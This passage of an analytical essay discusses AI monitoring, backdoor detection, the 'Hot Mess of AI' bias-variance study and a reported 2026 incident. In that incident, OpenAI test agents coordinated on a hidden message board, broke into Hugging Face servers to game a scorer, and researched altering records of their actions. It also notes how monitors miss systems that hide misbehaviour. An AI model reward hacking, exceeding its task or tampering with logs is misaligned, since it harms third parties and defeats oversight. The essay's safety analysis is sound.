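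When a reliable system has the wrong aim, the fault is in its reward. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classes distribution shift among the accidents that happen even though the designer has the right objective, so this case falls outside that group.

A defender could reply that the company measured calibration on the wrong question. If the system also had to estimate the probability that each fault had been repaired, and those estimates were calibrated, the company would see the problem at once. But to train the system to make those estimates, the company would need many examples in which it knew whether the fault had been repaired, and it could have used those examples to reward repairs from the start. The reply is a better argument for checking the system than for training it, because an audit of a few hundred closed complaints would expose the problem even if the company could never afford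 to audit them all.

### What monitoring could do about severe risks

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, do not claim that detectors give a system the right aim. They treat monitoring and alignment as separate problems, and put anomaly detection and calibration under monitoring. In a 2022 post that Hendrycks co-wrote on open problems in existential risk, the case for monitoring uses a formula from risk analysis:

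$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

Alignment reduces the hazard in the system itself, and monitoring reduces exposure by catching problems early. A monitor that stops half of all harmful actions halves the risk, whatever caused them, if the actions it stops are as bad as the ones it misses. That condition would not hold for a system that hides its worst behaviour.

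The post rates anomaly detection 3/3 for importance and calibrated uncertainty 2/3, but Critch gave the neighbouring field of OOD robustness 1/10. Some of the post's reasons for its ratings are stronger than others.

Misuse is one of the better cases for out-of-distribution detection. People who want to misuse an AI system have a reason to try new methods, because familiar ones are easier to catch, so novelty is some evidence of bad intent. A detector could trigger a safe fallback and alert a person, which would help whatever the AI's own aim is. Detection could help in the same way when scanning hospital samples for engineered microbes, though the likelihood ratio worked much less well on unknown bacteria than on images. Hendrycks and colleagues add that malicious users may use AI to evade detection.

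They also compare future AI developers with the operators of nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, who depend on early warnings. These warnings must catch most hazards and raise few false alarms, or the operators will stop paying attention. That is already hard when one hospital scan in a thousand is out-of-distribution, and catastrophic behaviour would presumably be far rarer.

Another goal in the 2022 post is to detect systems that game their objectives, deceive people or already cause harm on a small scale. This requires comparing what the system does with a record of acceptable conduct. A detector of this kind might well flag a bookkeeping system that suddenly began renting servers, but it wouldn't flag the complaints system, because the record would consist largely of the conduct the company objects to. A related proposal is to block actions that have no precedent. This seems sensible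 for irreversible actions, although it would also block many useful ones.

The argument for calibration is that people who can't tell when to trust a system may defer to it too much and give up control. The post compares uncertainty estimates to the dials in a chemical plant, which operators learn to ignore if the readings are unreliable. This is a good reason to expect calibration to reduce accidents, but a calibrated estimate only shows how likely an answer is to be right and doesn't explain why the system gave it.

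Uncertainty estimation also bears more directly on aims when a system acts on a learned model of human values. Such a system should be uncertain where moral theories disagree, so that it doesn't aggressively pursue a goal of dubious value. This resembles Plaut's proposal for agents that stay unsure of their objective. However, nobody can check moral uncertainty in the usual way, because there is no test set of agreed answers to hard moral questions.

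The post also lists criticisms, without endorsing them all. The most serious is that detecting a rogue system is useless once nobody can stop it. Detection will therefore help much more if misaligned systems first misbehave in small, visible ways than if they behave well until they can no longer be controlled.

### Unusual reasons instead of unusual inputs

Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss backdoors, hidden flaws that make a model misbehave only in circumstances an attacker has chosen. In their example, a face-recognition system lets anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery into a building. Because people often wear jewellery, an ordinary OOD detector may not flag the image, even though the system admitted the person because of the jewellery rather than their face.

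In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, proposed looking for such reasons directly. Its method, mechanistic anomaly detection, starts from a set of trusted examples and an explanation of how the network's internal activity produces its outputs on them. For each new input, the detector checks whether the same explanation accounts for the output. If it doesn't, the detector flags the input, even if both the input and the output look normal.

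ARC's standard illustration is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts whether a camera will show it. Let $a = 1$ if the diamond is in place and $b = 1$ if somebody has put a picture of it in front of the camera. The network predicts that the camera will show a diamond if either number is 1. In the trusted examples $b$ is always 0, so "the prediction equals $a$" explains every output. Suppose the network then evaluates a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture, so that $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. It still predicts that the camera will show a diamond, perhaps with its usual confidence. The explanation implies that it should predict no diamond, so the detector flags the plan.

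A 2018 argument by Christiano gives some reason for hope. Training makes a network intelligent only in the parts that do something during training. A malign failure requires that intelligence, so it probably depends on parts that are already active on familiar inputs, where researchers can study them.

The experiments so far have used much simpler substitutes for ARC's explanations. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A detector based on the models' internal activity flagged the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 95%. The same year, Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, built four text datasets in which measurements may indicate success either because the intended outcome occurred or because of tampering. Its methods beat simple baselines on most of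 the datasets but left much room for improvement. In later work at EleutherAI, performance varied considerably between tasks.

In these tests, the experimenters had planted the behaviour they were looking for, and behaviour that arises by itself may leave different traces. An unusual reason for an output can also be harmless, so false alarms remain a problem. ARC's full proposal requires a formal explanation of a large network's behaviour, which is well beyond existing methods.

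The approach also needs trusted examples in which the system did the right thing for the right reason. The complaints system closes complaints by discouraging customers both in training and in use, so a detector of abnormal reasons would treat discouragement as normal and not flag it.

### Systematic and scattered errors

How much the objection matters in practice depends partly on how advanced systems fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether models err consistently in one direction or unpredictably. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

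$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error.

Suppose a model answers a question with four options, and A is right. Over many attempts it picks A 20% of the time, B 60%, and C and D 10% each. Write each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and zeros elsewhere, and measure error as squared distance from the right list. The average answer is (0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1), so the squared bias is $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 1.02$. The variance is 0.58, the total error is 1.60, and the error-incoherence is 36%. A model that always picked B would have an error-incoherence of zero. (Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on log probabilities, and found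 similar patterns with squared error.)

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, since harder questions need more reasoning, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had similar accuracy but were substantially more incoherent.

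Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

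Supporters of reliability research can take this as evidence that failures on long tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Averaging several attempts also reduces the scatter. In an experiment with o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, but bias did not change. In the example above, averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to 0.058, and the average still favours B. An ensemble only removes errors that point in different directions, so a shared bias remains, as we would expect if the objection is right. Averaging is also hard to use for actions in the world, since an agent usually can't go back and try again.

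Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks probably involved no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what the designers wanted. Where such a mismatch exists, they expect it to account for most of the remaining error as models improve. They conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important, so both sides of the dispute can cite the paper.

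Critics objected most to the word "incoherence". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), the LessWrong writer RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, but it hardly ever errs and could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. He also argues that the small networks in the imitation experiment erred because they lacked ability, not good intentions, so their bias is little evidence of misalignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* questions the result on reasoning length, because long chains of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than short ones can, which would be a property of the questions rather than the models.

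In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, Sohl-Dickstein, one of the "Hot Mess" researchers, apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the findings. He pointed out that the framework does cover deception, since a system that deceives people in pursuit of a fixed goal would count as biased. That is right in principle, but a deceptive system that answered every test question correctly would show no bias until it stopped cooperating. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the effect of length their most robust finding and the relation with intelligence inconsistent, which is a fair account of the evidence.

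### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, agents had to exploit software flaws and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

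Some of the evidence suggests confusion in an unfamiliar setting. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Within hours, the agents had also worked out how to produce the data the test asked for. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted that data, but the agents wrongly believed it would also check how they had obtained it. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

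Even with that mistake corrected, the agents would still have acted against OpenAI's wishes, because they would have submitted the data and cheated successfully. Their written reasoning shows that agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. They also researched ways to alter the records of their own actions. One agent quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* judged the activity malicious and declined to take part.

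This was misalignment by Christiano's definition, and it fits his description of a malign failure. The agents stayed competent, organised themselves over several days and worked towards a passing score instead of the task the score was supposed to measure. Their aim seems to have been narrow, and the investigators' main findings show no sign of a wider plan against people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and notes that the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

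Training probably contributed to the attack. An internal research model drove most of it, and OpenAI said this model was "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work", according to CyberScoop. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes reward hacking as a common problem in training and warns that persistence can amplify misalignment. Training also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If so, the agents resembled the imagined complaints system more than a classifier facing strange photographs, because they already tended to chase the score before they met the new setting.

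The evidence about motives is limited. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They couldn't trace where the behaviour came from because earlier incidents in training were outside their scope. The incident also doesn't settle the dispute over "The Hot Mess of AI". Hundreds of agents went wrong in the same direction, which looks like bias, but the paper's measure compares independent attempts at one task, and these agents were reading one another's messages.

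Reliability methods could still have limited the damage. An agent that reported its task as impossible would have had no reason to attack anyone, though a test that gives credit only for retrieving the data does not reward saying so. The Next Web reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move around the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.
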